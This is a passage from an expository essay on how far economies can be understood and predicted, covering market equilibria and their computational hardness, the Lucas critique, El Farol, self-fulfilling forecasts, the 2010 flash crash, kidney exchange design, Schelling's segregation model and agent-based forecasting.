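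A market can also be unpredictable because it has several equilibria. Plott created a market for a single good in which, over some range, sellers offered less as the price rose, much as some people work fewer hours when their pay goes up. Supply therefore equalled demand at several prices. Nearby prices moved towards the stable equilibria and away from the unstable ones.

In one session Plott imposed a price ceiling just below an unstable equilibrium. The price hit the ceiling and immediately dropped to a lower, stable equilibrium. When Plott removed the ceiling, the price jumped back up, passed the unstable equilibrium and moved towards a higher stable one, although neither supply nor demand had changed. An official who knew only that the ceiling was well above the market price would have expected its removal to have no effect.

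Under Walras's rule, a price below an unstable equilibrium should fall, but in this jump the price rose past it. Plott took this as a sign that the theory was partly wrong, even though it had correctly identified which equilibria were stable.

### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

Scarf's market is in equilibrium when all prices are equal, which is easy to work out on paper, but Walras's rule never reaches those prices. In larger markets, finding an equilibrium may be hard with any method.

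Computer scientists study this using a class of problems called PPAD, for "polynomial parity arguments on directed graphs". Solving one is like searching a huge building in which every room has at most one way in and one way out. You start in a room with a way out but no way in, and look for a room with no way out. You can never come back to a room you have already visited, and the number of rooms is finite, so you must eventually reach one with no way out if you keep walking. A solution therefore exists, but a short description can specify a building with more rooms than anyone could walk through in the lifetime of the universe, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works. A problem is *PPAD-complete* if it belongs to this class and a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists,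 but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

Chen, Dai and colleagues (2009) proved in *Settling the Complexity of Arrow-Debreu Equilibria in Markets with Additively Separable Utilities* that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even when traders have simple tastes. How much such a trader values one good does not depend on how much they have of any other, and the value of an extra unit falls in steps. The tin users in the previous section had tastes of this kind, but their market was easy to solve because it had only one good besides money, and a dollar was worth the same to each of them however many they had. The hard cases have many goods, and a change in any price alters how much people can afford of all the others.

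Chen and Teng proved the same result for markets in which buyers start with money instead of goods (*Spending is not Easier than Trading*, 2009), and Vazirani and Yannakakis proved it independently. According to *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011), such results depend on the traders' tastes, and fast methods exist for some simpler tastes, such as when each extra unit of a good is worth the same to a trader.

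This matters for real markets because a market is itself a way of finding prices. If markets of this difficult kind always reached equilibrium in a reasonable number of rounds, with each trader doing only simple calculations, a programmer could solve every problem in PPAD quickly by simulating the traders. If those problems are as hard as most computer scientists think, some of these markets must take impractically long to reach equilibrium, or never reach it. This holds for any possible trading rules that people could follow with a modest amount of calculation. This obstacle differs from computational irreducibility, which concerns the work of predicting a particular process rather than finding a particular state.

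The argument has two important limits. PPAD-completeness concerns the worst cases, and real markets may be much easier. Real markets also need only come close to an equilibrium. Chen and colleagues partly addressed this second limit by showing that, unless PPAD problems are easy to solve, no method can deliver whatever accuracy we ask for in a time that grows only moderately with the accuracy and the size of the market. Their result leaves open whether a market could quickly get within, say, five per cent of balancing supply and demand, which would be good enough for most purposes.

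### When a market is orderly after all

The best-known condition that guarantees stability is that all goods are *gross substitutes*, meaning that a rise in the price of one good increases the excess demand for every other. Kenneth Arrow, H. D. Block and Leonid Hurwicz proved in 1959 that, under this condition, prices that follow Walras's rule converge to equilibrium from any starting point.

When goods are gross substitutes, the good whose price is highest relative to its equilibrium price must be in surplus. If all the other prices were too high by the same proportion, supply would equal demand for every good, because multiplying all the equilibrium prices by the same number does not change supply or demand. Lowering the other prices to their actual levels draws demand away from this good and leaves it in surplus, so its price falls. By the same reasoning, the price of the good that is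 cheapest relative to equilibrium rises. The gap between the two extremes keeps shrinking until it disappears. This argument fails in Scarf's economy because, at prices of 1, 1 and 2, the good with the highest relative price is not in surplus.

Many goods are not gross substitutes. For example, if petrol becomes much more expensive, people buy fewer cars. But gross substitutability is sufficient for stability, not necessary, and Plott notes that laboratory markets have often converged without it. His own version of Scarf's economy with the unwanted starting goods is an example. Markets are therefore stable more often than theorists can prove, though nobody has found a simple way to predict which ones will be.

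A market behaves like one large consumer, and has only one equilibrium, if everyone has exactly the same tastes and someone with twice the income buys twice as much of everything. But Gjerstad (1996), in *Multiple Equilibria in Exchange Economies with Homothetic, Nearly Identical Preferences*, showed that the market can have several equilibria if people's tastes are only nearly the same.

The Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem concerns how excess demand varies with prices while everyone's belongings stay the same. Nobody can observe this in a real market, where we see mainly the prices at which people end up trading. In *Testable Restrictions on the Equilibrium Manifold* (1996), the economists Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin instead studied what we could learn from those prices as supplies and incomes change. They found that some combinations of observations are impossible if people have fixed,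 consistent preferences and markets are in equilibrium.

An invented example shows how this can work even when we don't know what anyone bought. In one year a village has ten loaves of bread and one bottle of wine. Bread costs $2, wine costs $1, and Anna spends $6. There was only one bottle, so she spent at most $1 on wine and at least $5 on bread, which buys two and a half loaves. The next year the village has one loaf and ten bottles, bread costs $1, wine costs $2, and Anna again spends $6. This time she bought at most one loaf and at least two and a half bottles.

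In each year she could have bought the other year's goods for no more than $4.50 and had money left over, but she did not. If her preferences were consistent and she always wanted more bread and wine, she would not have made both choices, whatever the other villagers were like. So either her tastes changed or the market was out of equilibrium.

Brown and Matzkin's result answers the complaint that the theorem leaves economists with a theory no evidence could contradict, but it is less useful for predicting a market. It requires data on individual incomes or belongings, and it assumes that tastes stay the same between observations. If Anna's income had doubled between the two years, her second budget could have covered everything she could buy in the first, and there might have been no contradiction. The test also checks whether prices are in equilibrium but doesn't explain how they got there.

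Gjerstad's single-consumer case needs people to be identical, but Werner Hildenbrand tried to derive regular market demand from their differences. In *Market Demand* (1994), he asked when total demand for a good is sure to fall as its price rises. Income effects could prevent this, since some people buy more of a good when they become poorer. He argued that, averaged across households, these effects don't stop demand from falling if households' purchases become more spread out as income rises.

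Suppose that, among households with $100 a week, half buy two loaves of bread and half buy four. With $10 more, the first group would buy one loaf and the second six. The price of bread then rises by ten cents. The households that buy four loaves are effectively 40 cents poorer, so they buy 0.08 of a loaf less. Those that buy two are 20 cents poorer, so they buy 0.02 of a loaf more. Average demand falls because the people who buy the most bread lose the most from a higher price. The result would be different if the heaviest buyers switched away from bread as they got richer.

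Hildenbrand checked his condition against British and French surveys of household spending, and the data largely supported it. This is a better foundation than rationality alone, because it rests on a fact about real populations that could have turned out to be false. But the surveys show what richer households buy, not what a poorer household would buy if its income rose, so he had to assume that the poorer household would then buy roughly what richer ones do. He also took incomes as given, so his result applies much better to pensioners on fixed incomes than to Scarf's three consumers, whose incomes change whenever the prices of the goods they own change.

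## When the parts react to being understood

Hildenbrand treated household spending as a fact about the population, much as a meteorologist treats air pressure. Air does not respond to forecasts, and Rule 30 produces the same pattern whether or not anyone has studied it, though it is less clear whether a neural network can react to being studied. But people change their plans when they hear forecasts. For example, a newspaper that predicts a petrol shortage may cause one by sending drivers out to fill their tanks. A theory about an economy that was right when it was written can therefore become wrong once people act on it.

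### Inflation and unemployment

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips reported that British wages had tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. Economists built similar relations into large statistical models, which implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that the models could not support this conclusion, even if they forecast the next few months well.

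His argument starts with sellers who do not know why prices are rising. A baker in one of many towns, for example, finds that she can charge 5 per cent more for bread. If only her town's price has gone up, each loaf will buy more of everything else, so it is worth baking extra. If all prices have gone up by 5 per cent, she gains nothing by baking more. She sees her own price at once but learns the general price level only later, so she guesses that the rise is partly local and bakes a little more.

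When inflation is higher than people expected, sellers everywhere make this mistake together. Total output rises above its trend, and unemployment falls. In Lucas's model,

output above trend = *θβ* × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

Here *β* measures how strongly sellers respond when they think their own price has risen relative to others, and *θ* is the share of unexpected price variation that is local. This share is *θ* = *τ*²/(*σ*² + *τ*²), where *τ*² is the variance of local prices around the general level and *σ*² is the variance of the general level around what people expected.

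Suppose that *β* is 1, that the two variances are equal, so that *θ* is ½, and that people expect inflation of 3 per cent. Output will be 1 per cent above trend in a year with 5 per cent inflation, and 1 per cent below trend in a year with 1 per cent inflation. An economist who plots many such years will find that output is half a per cent higher for each extra point of inflation. She may advise the government to aim for 7 per cent inflation and keep output 2 per cent above trend. This works at first, but her data, though accurate, all came from years when people expected 3 per cent inflation. Once they expect 7 per cent, output returns to its trend.

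The slope of the trade-off can change too. If the new policy makes inflation so erratic that *σ*² is three times *τ*², *θ* falls to ¼. Sellers then attribute most price rises to general inflation, so a one-point surprise raises output only half as much as before.

To predict the effects of a new policy, an economist needs relations that stay the same when the policy changes. Lucas expected *β* to be fairly stable, because it depends on things like how easily sellers can store goods and how willing people are to work more now and less later. He saw no reason for *τ*² to vary systematically with the government's management of demand. Someone who knew both numbers, and how people would form expectations under the new policy, could work out the new trade-off in advance. But a good fit to past data does not show that a relation will hold under a new policy, since the economist's trade-off fitted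 her data perfectly. Even *β* might change for reasons other than policy, for example if bakers bought freezers.

Lucas also showed that the same policy can have very different effects depending on what people expect next. An investment tax credit lets a firm subtract part of the cost of new machinery from its tax bill. The best estimates of its effect assumed that firms regarded every change in the credit as permanent. But if firms expect the credit to disappear soon, they will hurry to buy machines they would have bought later. Lucas made a rough calculation for a credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one. Introducing it would raise investment about four and a half times as much as the usual method implied.

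He still praised the short-term record of forecasters, who kept adjusting their models to recent errors. He also thought economists could predict responses to a new policy if the government announced a clear rule and people understood it. But he doubted that any conceivable model could predict responses to a series of unannounced decisions.

The historical evidence is mixed. *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, by Alogoskoufis and Smith, used more than a century of British data and almost a century of American data. It found large shifts in the equations for wages when inflation began to behave differently, especially when countries left the gold standard in 1914 and when the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates broke down in the late 1960s. In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard found that the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates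 shifted substantially after October 1979, when the US Federal Reserve changed its policy to bring inflation down. But he found little direct effect on the Phillips curve until at least 1982. Lucas had dismissed the hope that such relations would change slowly enough for governments to rely on them for a few quarters. Blanchard's result suggests that they sometimes do for wages and prices, though much less so for financial markets.

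### The El Farol problem

Lucas's sellers can all eventually expect the right rate of inflation. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, W. Brian Arthur (1994) devised a problem in which people cannot all share a correct forecast. He imagined 100 people who like to hear Irish music on Thursdays at El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each goes only if they expect fewer than 60 people to be there. They cannot consult one another, and they know only how many came in past weeks.

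If everyone believes a forecast below 60, such as 30, all 100 people will go to the bar, and if everyone believes a forecast of 60 or more, such as 80, nobody will. Any forecast that everyone believes will therefore be wrong.

Arthur simulated what might happen instead. He wrote several dozen simple forecasting rules and gave each person, say, six or twelve of them at random. One rule predicted the same attendance as last week, another the same as five weeks ago, and another 100 minus last week's attendance. After attendances of 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35, these rules would predict 35, 76 and 65. Each person tracked the accuracy of their own rules and followed the best one.

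Attendance kept fluctuating, but its average always converged to 60. On average, 40 per cent of the rules in use predicted more than 60 people and the rest predicted fewer, although people kept changing which rule they followed. To see why, suppose 70 per cent of people have been expecting a crowd for some time. Only about 30 people will come, so rules that predict about 30 will gain followers and attendance will rise. Regular cycles disappeared too, because anyone who noticed that every third Thursday was busy would stay home on those nights.

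Arthur found it hard to make this explanation exact. Zambrano (2004) later showed mathematically why attendance comes to resemble a *mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium*, in which people choose at random with fixed probabilities and nobody could do better by changing their probabilities.

The average of 60 is a pattern prediction in Hayek's sense. Announcing it would not necessarily make it false, since it does not tell anyone which Thursdays will be quiet. But the average depends on people thinking differently from one another. If all 100 had the same set of rules, they would all follow the same one, and either everyone or nobody would come. Once Arthur had handed out the rules, the simulation involved no chance, so a second copy would have predicted every week's attendance exactly. But those predictions would have been wrong if the simulated people had been able to hear and believe them.

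### Forecasts that stay true once announced

A public forecast can still be correct when people react to it, as Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) proved in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Suppose farmers plant more wheat when they expect a higher price, so a public forecast of *P* dollars leads to a price of 12 − *P*/2. A forecast of $10 leads to a price of $7, and a forecast of $7 leads to $8.50, but a forecast of $8 leads to $8. The forecaster has to announce the price that will be right after farmers have reacted to the forecast.

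Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, writes the general result as *p* = *R*(*P*), where *P* is the public forecast, *p* is the outcome and *R* describes how people react. A correct forecast exists if *R* is bounded, meaning outcomes stay within a fixed range, and continuous, meaning a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. If the price must be between $0 and $12, for example, a forecast of $0 cannot be too high and a forecast of $12 cannot be too low. As the forecast rises from $0 to $12, it must be exactly right at some point, unless the outcome jumps.

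At El Farol the outcome does jump, from 100 people to none, when the forecast reaches 60. Suppose instead that we number the people from 1 to 100, and each goes if they expect fewer people than their own number. A forecast of 50 would then be correct, because the 50 people numbered 51 to 100 would go. Arthur's bar is so hard to forecast partly because everyone in his model has the same tolerance for crowds, while real people vary more.

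Knowing that a correct forecast exists is much easier than finding it. According to Palacio-Vera, the forecaster needs to know all the equations behind *R*, including how much people will believe the forecast. In the wheat example, suppose farmers would have expected $6 without the forecast, and now expect a price halfway between $6 and the forecast. The correct forecast is then $8.40 instead of $8.

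Grunberg and Modigliani's conditions may also be too simple for an economy with many uncertain markets. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public forecast, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* gives a more optimistic result, proving that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence them. But it uses a different standard of accuracy, which roughly requires that a chosen set of statistical tests cannot distinguish the predictions from the actual outcomes.

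An accurate forecast does not always show that the forecaster understands the system. If depositors withdraw their money only when they expect others to, either a forecast of a bank run or a forecast of calm will come true if everyone believes it. Palacio-Vera finds that when people copy what they expect others to do, a public forecast that everyone believes can be correct even if the forecaster could not have predicted what would have happened without it.

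### What happens to a pattern in share prices after publication

A pattern in share prices may stop being profitable when too many people find out about it. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, measured how much this happens. They collected 97 characteristics of shares that had predicted returns in 80 published studies. One was momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well. For each characteristic, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the lowest.

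They then compared three periods. Averaged over all 97, the monthly returns were:

| Period | Average monthly return |
|---|---|
| Years covered by the original study | 0.582% |
| After those years but before publication | 0.402% |
| After publication | 0.264% |

The middle period, which lasted nearly five years on average, makes it possible to separate the effect of publication from that of chance. Researchers who search enough data will find some patterns that are only luck, and these should disappear in new data, even before publication. McLean and Pontiff estimated that returns were 26 per cent below each pattern's earlier record in the middle period and 58 per cent below it after publication. Chance can therefore explain a fall of at most 26 per cent, and perhaps less, because some investors would have read the research before it appeared in a journal. McLean and Pontiff attributed the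 remaining 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the patterns from publication.

On average, the patterns did not disappear completely before publication, as they would have if they were purely luck, and investors changed what they did afterwards, which they would have had no reason to do if the extra returns were fair compensation for risk. Trading in the relevant shares increased after publication, and returns held up better where shares were risky or expensive to trade, as we would expect if investors were exploiting the patterns.

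The size of the effect is less certain. In a 2013 draft that covered 82 characteristics, McLean and Pontiff had estimated falls of about 10 and 35 per cent. Unpublished patterns found by computer searches of old data also seem to lose about half their returns in later years. Publication may therefore account for less than 32 points of the fall. The fall before publication also shows the risk of testing a theory of markets only on the data that inspired it.

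### Explaining a crash afterwards

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour, an event known as the flash crash. Investigators had far better records than economists usually have. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) reported that within two weeks the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had analysed data on more than 19 billion traded shares and on the best offers to buy and sell over 7,800 securities in every millisecond of the day.

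Staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) gave the official account that September, in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. Markets were already nervous about the debt crisis in Greece. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which Mother Jones (2010) identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program set to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

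High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very rapidly, were among the first to buy. They traded nearly 140,000 contracts but held on to few of them. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although longer-term buyers had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales, according to the official account quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. By 2:45 outstanding offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of that morning's level. The exchange then automatically stopped trading in E-minis for five seconds, after which their price steadied and began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling, and over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier.

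In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues looked more closely at the E-mini market, using records that identified the account behind every trade on that day and the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes in much the same way during the crash as before it, while the slower traders they called market makers did not. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. High-frequency traders also tended to buy just before prices rose, often taking the last contracts on offer at the old price.

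This supports the official account but is not independent of it, because the regulators drew on an early version of the same study. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by getting ahead of slower traders. In the summary of the published version, they say only that the high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell.

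In 2015, more than four years after the official account, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, he pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of *spoofing*, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone accepts. A large false order to sell can make other traders expect the price to fall, so they sell too. Spoofing works because the spoofer understands how other people and their programs interpret orders. In January 2020 a judge sentenced Sarao to a year of home detention. In *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, the Los Angeles Times said only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash. He admitted using his methods from at least January 2009 to April 2014, so they cannot have caused a crash every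 time he used them.

Researchers also disagree about the mutual fund company's role. Kirilenko and colleagues report that the data firm Nanex denied the company had placed any orders that would execute immediately, which would make its selling less likely to have driven the price down. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were of this type. They also argued that the usual link between the price of E-minis and that of a fund tracking the same index may have broken down. Easley and two co-authors found unusual signs of danger for market makers in the hours before the company began to sell. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

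Nervous traders, a large sale and some false orders could all have contributed. To find out how much each one mattered, investigators would need to know how prices would have moved without it. The trading records show who bought and sold, when and at what price, but not how each trader's program would have responded if the others had behaved differently.

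## What can be understood about an economy

Economists seldom predict recessions, even though recessions last far longer than the flash crash did and there are plenty of official figures to watch as one approaches. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (2018) compares forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. An, Jalles and Loungani counted a year as a recession if a country's output fell, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases. For each case, they checked whether private economists, on average, had expected output to fall.

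| Date of forecast | Recessions forecast (out of 153) | False alarms (out of 1,153 other years) |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 |
| April of the year itself | 84 | 27 |
| October of the year itself | 118 | 33 |

By October of a recession year, economists had still not recognised 35 of the 153 recessions. Growth forecasts made in April of the year before a recession were almost six percentage points too high on average, and those of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) were no better. The economist Andrew Brigden found that by the spring of a recession year, the IMF was projecting fewer than a quarter of the downturns that happened (BNN Bloomberg, 2019).

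An and colleagues consider two kinds of explanation for why forecasters miss recessions. Forecasters may lack information, because figures arrive late or their models rarely produce large swings. Or they may lack the incentive to predict a recession, if being wrong would harm their reputation more than being right would help it. Forecasters missed booms in much the same way, which An and colleagues take as some evidence that the problem is a lack of information.

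The table shows only eight false alarms in the April before. Any forecast that looks wrong because a government acted on it and prevented the recession would be among them.

But prediction is only one of the four grades of understanding. Economists can sometimes find out what one change did to an economy without being able to predict where the whole economy is heading.

### Measuring one effect

In April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania kept the old rate. This was a *natural experiment*, an event outside the researchers' control that affects one group but not a similar one. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the change, and published the results in *Minimum Wages and Employment* (1994).

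The average New Jersey restaurant had 20.4 full-time workers (counting two part-timers as one) before the minimum wage increase and 21.0 after it. In Pennsylvania the average fell from 23.3 to 21.2. Card and Krueger assumed that New Jersey's restaurants would have shrunk as much as Pennsylvania's without the increase. On that assumption, the increase added about 2.8 workers per restaurant, although the simplest theory of a competitive labour market predicts that it would reduce employment.

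They did not need a model of either state's economy for this, because subtracting one change from the other removes anything that affected both states equally. But it leaves in anything that affected only Pennsylvania, and most of the estimated effect comes from the fall there. David Neumark and William Wascher later collected payroll records that suggested New Jersey had lost jobs. Card and Krueger replied in 2000 with official payroll data that showed little effect in either direction. Doruk Cengiz and three colleagues later studied 138 increases in state minimum wages between 1979 and 2016, and found that the number of low-paid jobs barely changed in the five years after an increase.

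Economists therefore have good evidence about the effects of moderate increases in the minimum wage, but they agree less about the reasons for them. Employers with few rivals may have been paying workers less than their work was worth, or restaurants may have passed the cost on to customers. The reason matters to anyone who wants to double the minimum wage, because these explanations imply different limits. As Lucas's critique suggests, a relation that held for small increases may not hold for a large one.

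### An exchange whose designers understand it

Economists understand some markets much better than this because they designed them. One is for kidneys. A patient with kidney failure may have a relative who is willing to donate but whose kidney is incompatible, and almost every country bans the sale of kidneys. In the early 2000s the economists Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver worked out how such patients and their donors could exchange kidneys with other pairs.

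Suppose there are four patient-donor pairs. Pair 1 can swap with pair 2, pair 2 with pair 3, and pair 3 with pair 4. If pairs 2 and 3 meet first and swap, pairs 1 and 4 have nobody left to trade with, and only two patients receive kidneys. A computer that has the whole list will match pair 1 with pair 2 and pair 3 with pair 4, so all four patients receive kidneys.

In *Pairwise Kidney Exchange* (2005), Roth, Sönmez and Ünver proved that patients cannot gain by hiding which kidneys they could accept if the computer always arranges as many swaps as possible and decides between equally good plans by a fixed order of priority. The designers also had to deal with the risk that a donor would back out once their own relative had received a kidney. No contract can force someone to give up a kidney, so surgeons usually perform all the operations in a swap at the same time. American hospitals carried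 out a handful of these transplants in 2000 and about a thousand a year two decades later.

The designers have all four grades of understanding here. They know the rules, can rerun the matching on old data, can prove in advance that certain things will never happen, and can work out what a new rule, such as allowing three-way swaps, would change. They can do this because participants can do only a few things, such as submitting medical details and accepting or refusing a match. The computer also has all the facts it needs in one place, and no swap changes the price of anything else. In the wider economy, people can do things that nobody has listed, the relevant facts stay dispersed, and each trade can affect what others can buy.

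Even so, the designers' theory left out hospitals, which had their own reasons for holding patient-donor pairs back. The 2005 proof was correct, but it was about what patients would do. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found in *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (2019) that hospitals arranged most exchanges among their own patients instead of sending the pairs to national programmes, where they might have helped more people. They estimated that solving this problem could increase transplants by 30 to 63 per cent.

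### Growing a pattern

Nobody has a list of the rules people follow in an economy that no one designed. Some researchers guess at the rules, build a simulation, and see whether a familiar pattern appears. The economist Thomas Schelling did this with coins on a board in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971) to study how neighbourhoods might divide by race.

A small version is easy to work through. Twelve people, six X's and six O's, live on a grid of sixteen squares. Their neighbours are the people directly above, below, left and right of them (Schelling also counted diagonals). They are content if they have no neighbours or if at least half of their neighbours are of their own kind. We go along each row, starting at the top left, and move anyone who isn't content to the nearest empty square where they would be content. If two such squares are equally near, we choose the one that comes first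 in reading order.

```
start        after one round    after two rounds

X O X O      O O X .            O O X .
O . . X      O O X X            O O X X
X . . O      O X . .            O . X .
O X O X      O X . X            O . X X
```

The X in the top left corner begins with two neighbours, both O's. The nearest empty square also has two O's beside it, so this X moves one square further, to a place between two X's. Six others move in the first round and two in the second, and then everyone is content. All twelve pairs of neighbours were mixed at the start, but only two of thirteen are mixed at the end.

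Nobody wanted to live apart, and a mixed arrangement would have suited everyone:

```
X X O O
O . . X
O . . X
X X O O
```

Each person here has one neighbour of each kind, so nobody moves. The same people with the same preferences can therefore end up mixed or separated, depending on where they start. Schelling also found separation on larger boards with random starting positions. His model shows that segregation in a city does not prove that its residents want it.

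Joshua Epstein argued in *Agent-Based Computational Models and Generative Social Science* (1999) that researchers must grow a pattern in this way to explain how it emerges. A proof that a state is an equilibrium shows that people would stay there, but not that they could get there. In Scarf's three-consumer economy, for example, prices circle an equilibrium without reaching it. Epstein regarded rules that produce a pattern as only a candidate explanation, which researchers should then test against other evidence.

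Many different rules can produce the same pattern. Suppose the X's and O's did not care who lived next to them, but landlords refused to let any X live in the left half of the grid. The final map could be the same. Schelling acknowledged that he was leaving out organised discrimination and differences in income. Someone looking only at the map cannot tell which rule produced it, just as Braitenberg's onlooker could not tell from a cart's turn how its builder had wired it. The difference matters for policy because a law against discrimination by landlords would not change the neighbours' preferences. Records of whom landlords turned away would help to decide between the two explanations.

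A close match with history can mislead too. Epstein, Robert Axtell and colleagues simulated the Anasazi farmers of Long House Valley in Arizona from about 800 to 1350, and the simulated population rose and fell much as archaeologists believe the real one did. Marco Janssen repeated this work in 2009 and found that most of the match came from estimates of how many people the valley could feed, and that the rules for household behavior improved it only modestly.

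Another objection is that a simulation can be as hard to understand as the thing it copies. A person can follow nine moves on a small grid but not the decisions of millions of simulated people. In that position a modeller, like Hillis with his sorting programs, can reproduce a result but not explain it.

Still, a modeller can change one rule in a simulated economy and run it again, which a government can't do with a real one. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes how researchers used a simulation to study Canada's inflation after the pandemic. They attributed the inflation first to the rising cost of inputs, later to people expecting more inflation, and in its last phase to demand from firms as the economy reopened. Central banks want this kind of explanation, but it is only as good as the simulation's resemblance to Canada. Accurate forecasts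 would be some evidence of that resemblance.

### Forecasts from simulated economies

An *agent-based model* is a computer simulation in which many agents follow stated rules while researchers observe the totals. These models are the main tool of *complexity economics*, which studies economies as systems of interacting parts that may never reach equilibrium. The physicist Doyne Farmer, who helped model the London Stock Exchange with random orders, argued for this approach on the podcast Big Brains (2024). Economists usually assume that everybody makes the best possible decision given what everybody else does, and then solve the resulting equations. Farmer prefers to write down the rules of thumb that people actually use and simulate the consequences on a computer. He compared standard models to forecasting the weather from the average temperature, pressure and wind speed of the whole planet.

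As evidence, Farmer cited a forecast he and his colleagues made during the first Covid lockdown. On 21 May 2020, about halfway through the second quarter, they predicted that British output for that quarter would be 21.5 per cent below its level at the end of 2019. *In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) reports that the official estimate was 22.1 per cent. The median forecast from institutions and financial firms had been 16.6 per cent, and the Bank of England's had been about 30 per cent.

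Their model divides the economy into 55 industries, each with a stock of the inputs it uses. Every simulated day, each industry hires or fires workers, orders supplies, and produces as much as demand, its workers and its stocks allow. When one industry closes, its suppliers lose orders and its customers may run short. The hard part was deciding which shortages would stop production. Steelmakers buy restaurant meals, presumably for canteens and clients, so a model that treats every input as essential would shut down steel mills when restaurants close. A model in which any input can replace any other would let steelmakers use meals instead of iron. So Pichler and colleagues asked industry analysts which inputs each industry could not do without for two months.

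Afterwards they checked how much of their success had been luck. They tried 30 combinations of assumptions about the lockdown and about essential inputs. Under two of these, predicted output fell by about half, and the other predictions ranged from roughly ten percentage points too low to ten too high. When they repeated their original forecast with better data on stocks and a few small changes, the error in total output grew from 0.6 percentage points to 2.5.

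Individual industries were much harder to predict. The original forecasts for them were wrong by about 14 points on average. In the version of the model that Pichler and colleagues chose afterwards, car production fell to 63 per cent of its earlier level, but it actually fell to little more than 20 per cent. Air transport fell to about half in the model and to 3 per cent in reality. Some of these errors must have cancelled out in the total.

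The model did get some difficult cases right. The lockdown directly affected very few workers in either public administration or a group of scientific and technical services. Public administration carried on almost as before, while output in the other group fell by about a quarter because its business customers cut their orders. The model reproduced this difference. It isn't strictly agent-based, since it has only one firm for each industry and one household for the whole country. The researchers also had to supply the lockdown as an input, so the model didn't predict the recession on its own. Its results are better evidence that economists can trace the effects of a known shock than that they can predict one.

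Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, attempted something closer to ordinary forecasting. They simulated Austria person by person, with nearly nine million people and all the country's firms, and forecast its output from 39 different starting points between 2010 and 2019. They compared the results with those of four other methods:

- An *autoregression* predicts the next quarter's growth from the last quarter's.
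- A *vector autoregression* does this for several quantities at once, such as output, inflation and exports, and uses the last value of each to predict all of them.
- An *error-correction model* also assumes that some of these quantities drift back towards a long-run relation.
- A *DSGE model*, the kind that central banks often use, derives its forecasts from households and firms that plan ahead as well as they possibly can.

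The table gives the typical error for each, in per cent of output, calculated from the published results.

| Method | One year ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correction model | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Autoregression | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Agent-based model | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| DSGE model | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Vector autoregression | 1.8 | 5.8 |

The agent-based model, with its nine million simulated people, forecast output about as well as a single equation. Its errors were not significantly different from those of either autoregression. Poledna and colleagues claim only that the model can compete with standard methods, which is an achievement for a kind of model that had rarely been used to forecast anything. It also breaks its forecasts down by industry, which a single equation for total output cannot do. But nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because all the methods used figures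 that included later revisions, and Austria's tables of what each industry buys from the others appear four or five years late.

Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti (2025), in *Scaling and forecasting in a data-driven agent-based model*, repeated the work for Austria and extended it to Italy. They varied the number of agents from one for every 100,000 in the real economy to the full Austrian population, which made no difference to accuracy. They concluded that the simulated people are too much alike, and that detailed data about them contribute little to the forecasts. The way firms plan production may also explain why the model forecasts only as well as a single equation. Each firm adds the growth it expects to last quarter's demand, and it estimates that growth with an autoregression.

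*Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024), by other researchers, extends this approach to 38 countries and reports smaller errors than the original model. But none of the models it compares could forecast Austrian investment well.

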